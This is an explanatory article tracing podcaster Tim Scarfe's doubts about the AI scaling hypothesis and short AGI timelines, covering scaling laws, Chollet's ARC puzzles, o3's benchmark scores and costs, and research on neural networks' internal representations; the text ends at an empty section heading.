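# Tim Scarfe's doubts about the scaling hypothesis and short AGI timelines

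## 2020 to mid-2024: the scaling hypothesis and the case for measuring efficiency

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical interview show about artificial intelligence that he started in 2020 with two other YouTubers, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher. Scarfe has a doctorate in machine learning, and his regular co-interviewer, Keith Duggar, has a doctorate from MIT. According to YesPress' company profile, *Machine Learning Street Talk* (2026), the London-based show has about 220,000 YouTube subscribers and is aimed at engineers and research scientists. Sponsors partly fund the show. MLST discloses that one of them is Tufa Labs, a Zurich lab that competes on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which are important to Scarfe's case.

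Scarfe doubts both the scaling hypothesis and short timelines, which people often conflate. The scaling hypothesis is that broadly current methods will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) if given more computing power, data and parameters. AGI is a disputed term for AI that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work. Short timelines are forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years.

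The scaling hypothesis and short AGI timelines could each be true without the other. If scaling suffices but takes a billion times more computing power than anyone owns, AGI might still be fifty years off. If scaling falls short because current methods lack some ingredient, but a lab finds that ingredient soon, AGI could come quickly even though the scaling hypothesis was false. The researchers in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* are at least close to this second position, and their backers presumably don't plan to wait fifty years. So an argument that current systems learn inefficiently bears first on the scaling hypothesis. To argue from it that timelines are long, a sceptic also needs the premise that nobody will fix the inefficiency soon.

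### What a scaling law predicts

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern expressed surprise that such a large increase in size had not led to diminishing returns, and concluded that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities when they have more data and computing power. A sceptical blog post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, quotes Gwern's strongest wording, that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale then out of reach.

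Some of the measurements behind this optimism came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss of each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against computing power on logarithmic axes, they got a nearly straight line, which corresponds to the formula

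L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the computing power spent on training and C₀ is a constant. The formula holds when model size and data grow in step with computing power.

Because the exponent is small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, a little over a million, because (2^20)^−0.05 = 1/2.

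Halving the loss is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the scale is logarithmic. A model with a loss of 2 gives the correct token a typical probability of about 14%. Ten times the compute raises that to 17%, and a million times raises it to 37%. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. So, based on the formula alone, someone could fully accept the scaling hypothesis and still hold fairly long timelines, depending on how low the loss has to go.

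The line also describes a particular training recipe, and better recipes move it. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. A 70-billion-parameter model beat a 280-billion-parameter one trained with the same amount of compute, because it was trained on more text. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, complains that people now treat scaling laws as almost trivial, when scaling is harder than that in practice.

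A larger problem for forecasters is that they can't tell from the loss which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over every token in the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from hopeless on those tokens (a loss of 5) to perfect (a loss of 0). The overall loss falls by 0.00005, too little to notice on a plot. Something like this happened with GPT-3. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit additions right about half the time. The full model got essentially all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones, though the loss had fallen smoothly across the same range of sizes.

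Some of that jump comes from how the test is scored. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, will get a whole five-digit answer right only 33% of the time. At 95% per digit, it will get the whole answer right 77% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability on an all-or-nothing test. But this explanation helps only once somebody has chosen the task and seen the scores. Before that, neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can tell from the curve whether a bigger model will reason like a scientist.

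### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

If a falling loss can't settle the matter, what should people measure? The answer that most influenced Scarfe came from François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the Keras programming library. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill. Enough training data, or enough hand-written knowledge, will produce a high score on almost any fixed test. Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In schematic form:

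intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from anything the learner has encountered before. Priors are what the learner knows before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a program both learn an unfamiliar card game and end up choosing the best move 90% of the time. The person needed 50 practice hands and the program needed five million. Assume that each also had prior knowledge worth another 50 hands and that the difficulty is 1. If the score is skill times difficulty, divided by prior knowledge plus practice, the person scores 0.9/100 and the program scores 0.9/5,000,050. By this measure the person is about 50,000 times more intelligent, though they would do equally well in a tournament. If the tournament used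 hands that the program had already practised, the program's difficulty term and score would both drop to zero.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's full measure for a real system, because it expresses difficulty, priors and experience as the length of the shortest computer program that captures them, and no general method exists for finding that length. So he also built a practical stand-in, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

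An ARC-AGI-1 task is a visual puzzle on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver sees a few example pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, then gets a new input and has to produce its output with every cell correct. In one task, the input has green lines on a black background, and the output fills any area they enclose with yellow. Most people see the rule in seconds. Each task has its own rule, and the rules draw on knowledge that small children have, such as what counts as an object, how to count, and simple geometry. Chollet made 1,000 tasks and kept 200 of them private.

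The format limits priors and experience fairly well, but the score measures only skill. A team could generate millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on them, so that part of its score came from extra training data, as Chollet had warned. It could also spend thousands of dollars on computing power for a single puzzle. This gap between the definition and the test mattered in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%.

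### Scarfe's statements on GPT-3, Chollet and interpolation

Between June and November 2020, Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) gave all or part of at least six episodes to GPT-3. In the first, *OpenAI GPT-3*, published on 6 June, Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten worked through chapters headed "Is GPT-3 reasoning?" and "Memorization machines". In an undated episode, *Explainability, Reasoning, Priors and GPT-3*, Scarfe and Duggar discussed priors versus experience in neural networks, with Chollet's puzzles at the end. By 8 November MLST had a chapter called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds", though it isn't clear from the title in which direction.

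Three weeks later the presenters had access to the model and tried it on camera. Machine Learning Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, a repost of that episode's description, lists chapters that include tests on sorting in Python, analogies between strings of characters, and a substitution cipher. The presenters seem to have chosen these tests to find the limits of what the model had memorised, since a cipher with a new key can't be in the training text. The description also includes the question of whether GPT-3 was a step towards AGI, for viewers to decide. None of these notes contains a verdict in Scarfe's own words.

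Scarfe's clearest statement comes from the notes that Machine Learning Street Talk published with its 16 April 2021 episode, on which Chollet was the guest. The notes are unsigned and in the first person, but Scarfe almost certainly wrote them, because the narrator of the notes to a February 2022 episode is "myself, Dr. Tim Scarfe". He wrote that Chollet's 2019 paper "had a huge impact on my thinking", and that he had never seen such clarity of thought in another person.

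The rest of the note summarises Chollet's views. He thinks neural networks work well for continuous problems, where a small change in the input means a small change in the answer, but are poorly suited to reasoning and planning. In his view, broad generalisation from a few examples will need program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, perhaps guided by a neural network. Scarfe reported these views with obvious admiration, but that doesn't mean he agreed with all of them. The note gives no date for AGI.

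The argument then turned to interpolation, a word that critics of deep learning used for producing outputs that lie between or recombine training examples. On 28 February 2022, Scarfe explained to viewers the spline theory of neural networks, which makes the critics' worry concrete. The most common simple kind of network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an engineer trains it on a section of a wave, it fits the curve closely with many short straight pieces. Beyond the last training point, the final piece continues in a straight line instead of following the wave.

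Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already criticized the word "interpolation" on Scarfe's show, in an episode of 4 January 2022. In the strict geometric sense, a new input counts as interpolation only if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses the training data. LeCun and his co-authors argued that in high dimensions this almost never happens.

A rough calculation with 1,000 training images of 10,000 pixels each shows why. It treats the pixels as independent, which real pixels aren't. For a new image to lie inside the shape, each of its pixels must at least fall between the darkest and lightest training values at that position. The chance of this is 999/1001, or 99.8%, for one pixel, but about two in a billion for all 10,000. By this standard nearly every prediction is extrapolation, even a very easy one, so the claim that a model "only interpolates" is false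 and uninteresting.

In the notes Machine Learning Street Talk declared that the discussion had "completely changed how we think about neural networks". Scarfe belongs to that "we", though again the notes stop before saying what the new view was. LeCun's point does damage a popular argument against scaling. It leaves Chollet's argument standing, because generalisation difficulty never depended on convex shapes. A sceptic can ask instead whether a model carries a rule past the cases it has met, for example by removing all long sums from its training text and then setting it fifteen-digit additions. (Scarfe himself later put more weight on internal structure, and by July 2026 he was arguing that language models reach right answers through "fractured, entangled representations", as Machine Learning Street Talk reports.)

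No statement by Scarfe about GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has turned up. The closest is a conversation on 2 July 2023 in which he and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative deep learning, reviewed the Munk Debate on whether AI threatens human existence. In its published summary, Machine Learning Street Talk attributes most of the views to both of them, including that language models "remain narrow in scope" and that human-level AI still lacks several components, among them a body, emotions and common sense. The one argument it attributes to Scarfe alone is his complaint that LeCun, who argued that AI is not an existential threat, gave so few details about its current limitations that the discussion sank into "philosophy".

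The same summary assumes that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence and leaves open only how and when, a milder position on timelines than a reader might expect from a sceptic. The word "narrow", however, is hard to defend in its ordinary sense, because by July 2023 the same model could write code, translate, and pass professional exams. It makes sense only by Chollet's definition, under which a system with a thousand skills is still narrow if it struggles to learn a new one from a few examples.

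### Does efficiency matter if training happens once?

Someone who believes in scaling can accept Chollet's whole definition and still argue that if the finished system does the work, it doesn't matter how much text went into training it. A human takes about twenty years to train and can't be copied, while a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as customers will pay for. Hage, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, gives an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3's training, which over 100 million uses comes to under five cents per use, before running costs.

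This is a good reply for work that resembles the training data, and the definition of intelligence doesn't count against it there. It is weaker for work that doesn't, because the developer has to gather new data and train again for each new kind of problem, so the cost is no longer one-off. How serious that is depends on how much human intellectual work is unlike the training data, and neither side had a good estimate of that in these years. A system that could do every existing job but needed a new training run for each new one would also meet the "do" half of the definition of AGI but fail the "learn" half. Transformer makes a version of this point, saying that a model's weights are "frozen in time" after training, so unlike an animal, it doesn't go on learning from what it does.

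The scaling side's second reply, which bears more directly on Scarfe, is that models do learn new tasks after training, from examples in the prompt. Machine Learning Street Talk explained the mechanism in its notes of June 2020. The user writes a few solved cases into the input, such as labelled restaurant reviews, and then adds an unlabelled review. The model has to infer the task from this text, and its weights don't change. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so the examples and the new case had to fit into roughly 1,500 words. Hage calls this ability to learn from examples the basis for the scaling hypothesis. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled an initial consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, and judged that the hypothesis had held up.

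Whether learning from a prompt counts as efficient depends on whether the model's earlier training counts as experience. If GPT-3's training is part of its priors, its experience on a new task is a handful of examples, much like a person's. If the training is experience, the model read about 300 billion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. But Chollet's formula has both priors and experience in the denominator, so the training lowers the score either way. Proponents of scaling can answer that people also start with priors, from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that nobody knows how to measure those.

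There is evidence that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt depends heavily on their training data. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, whose work Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) covered on 7 April 2022, gave models arithmetic problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. The models did much better on numbers that appeared often in their training data than on rare ones. Someone who has learned to multiply doesn't do better with 24 than with 23 just because they have seen 24 more often. In its notes, MLST took the result as proof that language models do well on reasoning tasks only because they memorise. That overstates the finding, because the correlation shows that familiarity helps, but a model could still have a partly general method that works less reliably on unfamiliar numbers.

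The ARC puzzles test the second reply almost directly, since each one gives a few examples in the prompt followed by a new case. By Chollet's later figures, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Four years of scaling had made models far more useful but had barely improved their performance on small puzzles with unfamiliar rules. This supported the doubt about scaling, at least for models that answered directly. The support for doubts about timelines was weaker, because a 5% score doesn't show how hard the missing part will be to build. To find out, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes in June 2024, with the grand prize requiring a score of 85%.

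## Late 2024 to September 2025: reasoning models, o3 and ARC-AGI

Scarfe's show, Machine Learning Street Talk, released two long episodes featuring Chollet while the $1 million contest was running. *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (12 October 2024) was a film of his keynote at the AGI-24 conference, and *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (6 November 2024) was an interview. According to the interview's notes, Chollet believes language models have "near-zero intelligence" because they can't handle new situations. Scarfe is not known to have adopted Chollet's phrase.

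After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, Scarfe and Duggar recorded an episode about it. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, they "critically analyse claims about AI reasoning" and spend twenty minutes testing the model on a logic puzzle. In January 2025, Scarfe said that until o3 he had believed no system could solve ARC-style puzzles by predicting the answer grid directly. He had assumed that a solver would need to write programs and combine their parts in new ways.

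ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, calls a model "transductive" if it tries to predict the output grid without first writing a program that fits the task. In the puzzle with green outlines, a transductive model produces the colours of the answer cell by cell. An inductive solver writes a rule, such as "paint yellow every black cell that has no path to the edge", tests it on the example pairs, and applies it to the new grid if it works. Induction looks safer because the examples can expose a bad rule, and Scarfe believed that ARC also required it.

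### What a reasoning model does differently

A plain language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If it has 100 layers and has to answer immediately, it can do at most 100 steps in sequence, so it can't solve a problem that needs 500 dependent steps unless it has learned a shortcut. Critics often contrast this with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can run for as many steps as a problem needs. Scarfe and Duggar gave the comparison a chapter in their o1 episode.

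The limit loosens if the model writes down intermediate results, because each new token gets its own pass through the layers and the model can read what it has already written. For years, users got this effect by asking models to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models such as o1 to do this without being asked, largely by rewarding chains of steps that end in correct answers. The intermediate text isn't necessarily a true record of how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports growing doubts on this point among researchers, including Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who calls the text "mumblings".

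A model can use test-time compute, the computing power it uses while answering, to produce longer chains of thought or more of them. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has built her own ARC-like tests, explains the second option, in which the system attempts the same puzzle many times and returns the most common answer.

Voting of this kind helps only when the model already tends towards the right answer. Suppose it produces the correct grid on 40% of attempts and no single wrong grid on more than 10%. One attempt fails 60% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 attempts almost never fails. If the model instead produces the correct grid on 20% of attempts and two particular wrong grids on 30% each, a vote over 1,000 attempts will almost always fail, even with the two guesses that ARC allows.

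The first reasoning models did little to settle the debate over scaling. The full version of o1 solved about 32% of ARC-AGI-1, far more than GPT-4o but well short of the 85% target. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written about the preview version, maintained that AGI still needed new ideas. But *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) used research on the same preview model to argue that language models now looked more likely to scale straight to AGI and that people should shorten their timelines.

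### The o3 result and its cost

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers don't publish but send to companies' servers for testing. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% and stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5%. On the 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% with six attempts and 91.5% with 1,024.

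The cheaper run on the public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize didn't initially publish a price for the expensive run, so the programmer Simon Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) and got $1.15 million, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since recalculated using the price of a later OpenAI model, which puts the semi-private runs at $26 and $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle it had paid people. Its revised table also lists $66,772 for the cheap public run, which looks like a mistake, since the listed 111 million tokens at $80 per million come to about $8,900.

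Using 172 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. At the revised prices, the expensive run cost an extra $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or some $38,000 per additional puzzle. The improvement looks better when measured by failures, which fell by almost half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

Dividing the total token count by the number of puzzles and attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, roughly the length of a short novel. The extra money in the expensive run therefore bought more attempts rather than longer ones, and the 11.8-point gain mostly reflects voting among them. The jump from 5% to 75.7% needs more explanation, and o3 made it at a cost of $17 to $26 a puzzle. Criticism that focuses on the $4,560 figure addresses the less important result.

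### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. Mitchell objects that a solver shouldn't need extensive training on ARC, or even any. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven if GPT-4o had no such training. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how many points it added.

However, Chollet published the training puzzles so that developers could use them. Someone who has practised on 300 of them knows the format and some common tricks but still has to work out the rule of each new puzzle. The leading entrants in the 2024 contest had also trained on ARC puzzles, often on many altered copies, and the best reached 55.5% on the private test. The training probably helped o3, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a 70-point gap.

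A stronger reason to doubt the benchmark is ARC Prize's disclosure, in the same announcement, that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. If many narrow methods combined can score that high, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 isn't strong evidence of general intelligence in o3 or any other system.

OpenAI never released the December model to the public. It confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. That version scored only 53% on the semi-private puzzles at its medium setting.

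### Scarfe's concession and Chollet's

The Chollet interview that Scarfe published on 9 January 2025 was not a reaction to o3. According to the notes to *Francois Chollet* (2025), Chollet knew about o3's result when they spoke but wasn't allowed to mention it. Two weeks later Scarfe released an interview with Kambhampati, "Do o1 models search?", about how o1 might work and why it cost so much to run. The claims in its published summary are not attributed to Scarfe.

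Scarfe reacted to o3 at an event in Zurich in early January. Tufa Labs' *Tufa AI Meetup (2/n)* billed him and the ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize, as leaders of a panel on ARC and o3. In the show's paraphrase, Scarfe began by saying that o3 had made him fundamentally change his views, because he had thought it was impossible to solve this kind of puzzle by predicting solutions directly. The same summary lists contamination of the test data and the cost of $17 a puzzle as open questions. He also described using o1 through OpenAI's most expensive subscription as "genuinely unreal". No post of his about o3 has turned up that adds to this.

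That is a real concession, and arguably he didn't need o3 to make it, because the ARChitects, who were sitting beside him, had scored 53.5% by predicting grids directly. They used a single graphics card and had 12 hours for 100 puzzles. Their language model writes an answer grid one token at a time, and a search follows every continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, at most ten complete answers can qualify, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

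The system, which never writes a program, then rotates or flips the puzzle, uses the same model to estimate how probable each surviving answer is in the new view, and multiplies the probabilities. An answer that gets 50% in one view and 2% in another scores 0.01, so it loses to one that gets 30% in both and scores 0.09.

Whether o3 counts against Scarfe's old belief depends on how it works, and OpenAI disclosed little about that. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which are promising. He regarded each chain as a program written in ordinary language. If he was right, o3 does roughly what Scarfe had thought necessary, and Scarfe could have claimed to be right all along. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) describes similar behaviour without a second model. In its account, o3 proposes solutions, tests them in its own text, and repeats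 until one works. The text sometimes includes discussion of whether to give up and guess.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the talk of search was misguided and that o1 and o3 might each be a single language model generating text in the normal way. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he reconsidered an earlier theory that o1 checks each reasoning step with a verifier as it answers. If Lambert was right, an ordinary network with better training had done what Scarfe thought needed a different kind of system, and Scarfe's concession was fully warranted.

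Chollet changed his views as much as Scarfe did, but Scarfe gave up part of his theory, while Chollet kept his own theory that adaptation requires program search and concluded that o3 was doing it. He called o3 a breakthrough, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated", and credited it with adapting to tasks it had never seen. In January he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed some fluid intelligence, meaning an ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but gave little indication of how much. He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

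Chollet also argued that o3 proved "architecture is everything", since no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. The claim about GPT-4 is plausible, given how little ARC scores had moved between 2020 and 2024. But "architecture is everything" is too strong if Lambert was right, because the training had changed while the architecture hardly had. People who believe in scaling can reasonably count reinforcement learning on a language model as a "broadly current method".

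The damage to the case for long timelines was greater. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* recounts that in June 2024 Chollet doubted that scaling-driven approaches would crack ARC and thought existing methods had plateaued, though he called the question an empirical one. Six months later a lab had found at least one of the missing ingredients. A sceptic could still say that scaling the old methods had failed, but it was much harder to argue that whatever was missing would take decades to find.

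### ARC-AGI-2 and the falling price of a puzzle

Chollet and Knoop launched ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grid format, on Scarfe's show on 24 March 2025. Machine Learning Street Talk's *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025) explains that at least two people had solved each puzzle in testing, and that the designers had chosen puzzles that the leading reasoning models couldn't solve. The cheaper December version of o3 scored about 4% in partial testing; Chollet had earlier forecast a score under 30%.

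That low score is to be expected if designers remove the puzzles that current models can solve, however capable those models are. There were still many puzzles that were easy for people and hard for o3, which is a real difference between them. But results on puzzles selected this way can't show how large the difference is across all puzzles, or how long it will last.

In September 2025 Jeremy Berman, a research scientist at the start-up Reflection AI, scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Scarfe interviewed him for Machine Learning Street Talk's *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025). Berman's earlier system for ARC-AGI-1 had used a language model to write many Python programs, tested them on the example pairs, and had the model revise the best ones over several rounds. The new system did the same with instructions in plain English. A strong reasoning model followed each set of instructions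 on the examples, and the system checked the results against the known answers. English helped because five bullet points could describe a rule that took dozens of lines of Python.

This was induction again, with a language model both writing the rules and applying them. It gives some support to Scarfe's old intuition that writing down a rule helps, but not to his belief that nothing else could work. Systems with little computing power did worse. MindsAI, which had by then joined the show's sponsor, Tufa Labs, came third in the 2025 contest with 12.64%, according to ARC Prize. It had scored 55.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI a year earlier.

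Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6% of ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, so both versions were close to saturated by late 2026. ARC-AGI-1 had remained largely unsolved for about five years before o3, while the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to 84.6% in under a year.

GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12 a puzzle, more than twice what ARC Prize had paid people but around 390 times less than o3's expensive run a year earlier, for a slightly higher score. The price per puzzle was therefore a short-lived objection to reasoning models. Chollet had expected this, and warned in his o3 announcement that people should plan for such systems to become competitive with human work fairly soon.

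Cheaper answers don't show that the newer models learn more efficiently in Chollet's sense, because his formula doesn't include electricity costs. A developer can cut the cost per puzzle by training a model on more puzzles beforehand, which lowers its efficiency by Chollet's measure but improves its position on a chart of cost against score. ARC Prize called cost only an "initial proxy" for efficiency. The fall in price therefore answers the complaint about money but not the one about learning efficiency, which still has no good measurement.

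### Did Scarfe move the goalposts?

When o1 appeared, some people who expected rapid progress predicted that sceptics would respond to each success by changing the test. Mitchell's complaints about compute don't seem to be an example, because she traces the wish for solvers that use little of it to Chollet's 2019 paper, and the contest limited running time and hardware from the start. Chollet had also said repeatedly during 2024 that passing ARC wouldn't amount to AGI, and ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022.

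Scarfe had two criteria before o3. The first was his belief that ARC puzzles need programs. The evidence for it is his own account from January 2025, but people seldom invent past mistakes. He dropped the belief when the results went against it, which is the opposite of moving the goalposts. The second was skill-acquisition efficiency, from the Chollet paper that Scarfe had praised in 2021. A high score alone could never have met this criterion, but without a way to measure efficiency, o3 couldn't clearly fail it either.

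Cost is a less certain case. The organisers had stated this criterion in advance, but Scarfe made no statement before o3 that treated the price of solving a puzzle as a test of intelligence. His panel discussed it only once there was a high score to explain.

His later criteria are more open to the charge. No puzzle score could resolve his complaint about internal structure, which Machine Learning Street Talk sums up as "performance, not competence" in its July 2026 notes, and no known statement of it by Scarfe predates o3. Creativity is a partial exception. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) trace their work on it to a discussion just over two years earlier, well before o3, though they published afterwards.

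Adding a criterion is reasonable rather than evasive when a test turns out to be weaker than it looked, and the 81% from pooled contest entries was a good reason to think ARC-AGI-1 was weak. Chollet gave an end point for his process, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Scarfe had given no such end point by September 2025, so it is difficult to say what result would have changed his mind a second time.

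## Mid-2025 to January 2026: from efficiency to understanding and creativity

In August 2025 Scarfe read a paper that changed his main objection to language models. Until then he had mostly followed Chollet in objecting that they need too much training to learn something new. Afterwards he put more weight on how their knowledge is organised internally. Scarfe and Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, call reading the paper "the breakthrough" in their work on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, the January 2026 article that is Scarfe's fullest written statement on AI.

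*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) questions the belief, which it calls representational optimism, that good internal organisation develops by itself as developers add data and computing power. One co-author is Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist whom Scarfe had interviewed several times. The paper's main evidence comes from a website that Stanley had helped to create in 2007.

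### Two networks that draw the same skull

On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures roughly the way people breed dogs. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation of variants. Each image came from a small neural network that computed each point's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. An algorithm varied the networks at random, nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

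Kumar and colleagues took the layout of the skull network, gave it new random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The copy looks identical to the original. Each network's only inputs are positions in the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Nobody could display that for a language model. The researchers could also draw the activity of each neuron as an image and see how the two networks built up the skull.

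In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy has twelve layers of patchwork before any such symmetry appears in its final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture was still a skull. In the copy, changing any weight produced a meaningless distortion. The researchers call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because unconnected parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

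A much simpler example shows how two systems can agree on every input and still differ in this way. System A computes w·|x|, with w = 2. System B computes a·x when x is positive and b·(−x) when x is negative, with a = b = 2. Both produce the same V-shaped graph. Changing w to 3 keeps A's graph symmetrical, but changing only a to 3 makes B's lopsided.

If both systems then have to learn 3|x| from examples in which x is always positive, A learns w = 3, which is also correct for negative x. B learns a = 3 but leaves b at 2, so its output is wrong for every negative x.

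Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference between the skulls. Picbreeder's users found symmetry between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Having no target may matter more than using evolution. In an earlier experiment, Stanley and a colleague ran the same evolutionary algorithm with finished Picbreeder images as targets, and the resulting networks were far more bloated than the originals.

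Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison "wasn't exactly fair", because a network that only has to draw one picture can memorise it. They point out that diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, do learn interesting structure when they train on more images than they can memorise.

The comparison is unfair in a second way. Every Picbreeder generation consisted of altered versions of earlier networks, and users kept the ones that still looked interesting, so the process favoured networks that stay sensible when their weights change. Akarsh Kumar described this to Scarfe's show as "an implicit selection pressure for evolvable things". Changing single weights therefore tested the evolved network on a kind of change that its ancestors had survived many times and the copy had never faced. The difference between the networks is real, but the skull is a favourable case for the theory,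 and the network that produces it is tiny and very different from a language model.

### If the picture is right, why look inside?

Someone who believes in scaling can ask why anybody should prefer one of two perfect skulls. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist perspective on creativity, which considers the observable qualities of the outputs, from an ontological one, which considers the system itself. From the functionalist perspective, the two skulls are equally good.

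Budd and Scarfe accept part of this, since they don't think a jet is "pseudo-flying" just because it flies by a very different process from an albatross. They object to the processes in current AI systems because the systems make mistakes when the input changes slightly, their skills transfer badly to new tasks, and their outputs are derivative. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the underlying idea in general terms: two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ once someone intervenes to change something.

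Their best example is KataGo, a Go program stronger than the AlphaGo system that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2022 a team led by Adam Gleave trained programs that beat KataGo up to 97% of the time without playing Go well. They won by provoking serious blunders, which a human expert could learn to do too. KataGo's developers then trained it against this kind of attack, but the attackers still won 17.5% of their games.

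This is good evidence that a superhuman record can hide a serious weakness. It is weaker evidence for studying a system's internal structure, because Gleave's team found the weakness by searching for opponents that could beat KataGo and didn't need a theory of how it works inside.

On transfer, Budd and Scarfe note that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, couldn't adapt to one changed rule unless its developers retrained it. They expect Magnus Carlsen would adapt at once. That's probably true, but AlphaZero was a poor stand-in for language models even in 2025. A user can explain a changed rule to a language model in a sentence, though that doesn't guarantee the model will play well.

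Brittleness and poor transfer are both failures of performance that appear on unusual inputs or when the task changes. If a system handled unusual inputs and learned new tasks from a few examples, there would be few failures left to blame on its internal structure. So internal structure seems more useful as a way to predict undiscovered failures than as a separate requirement for intelligence.

It could also predict how easily a system learns, as in the example with the two V-shaped graphs. Changing single weights tests this only indirectly. A more direct test would be to train both skull networks to draw a second skull, perhaps a winking one, and count the steps each needed.

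### From skulls to language models

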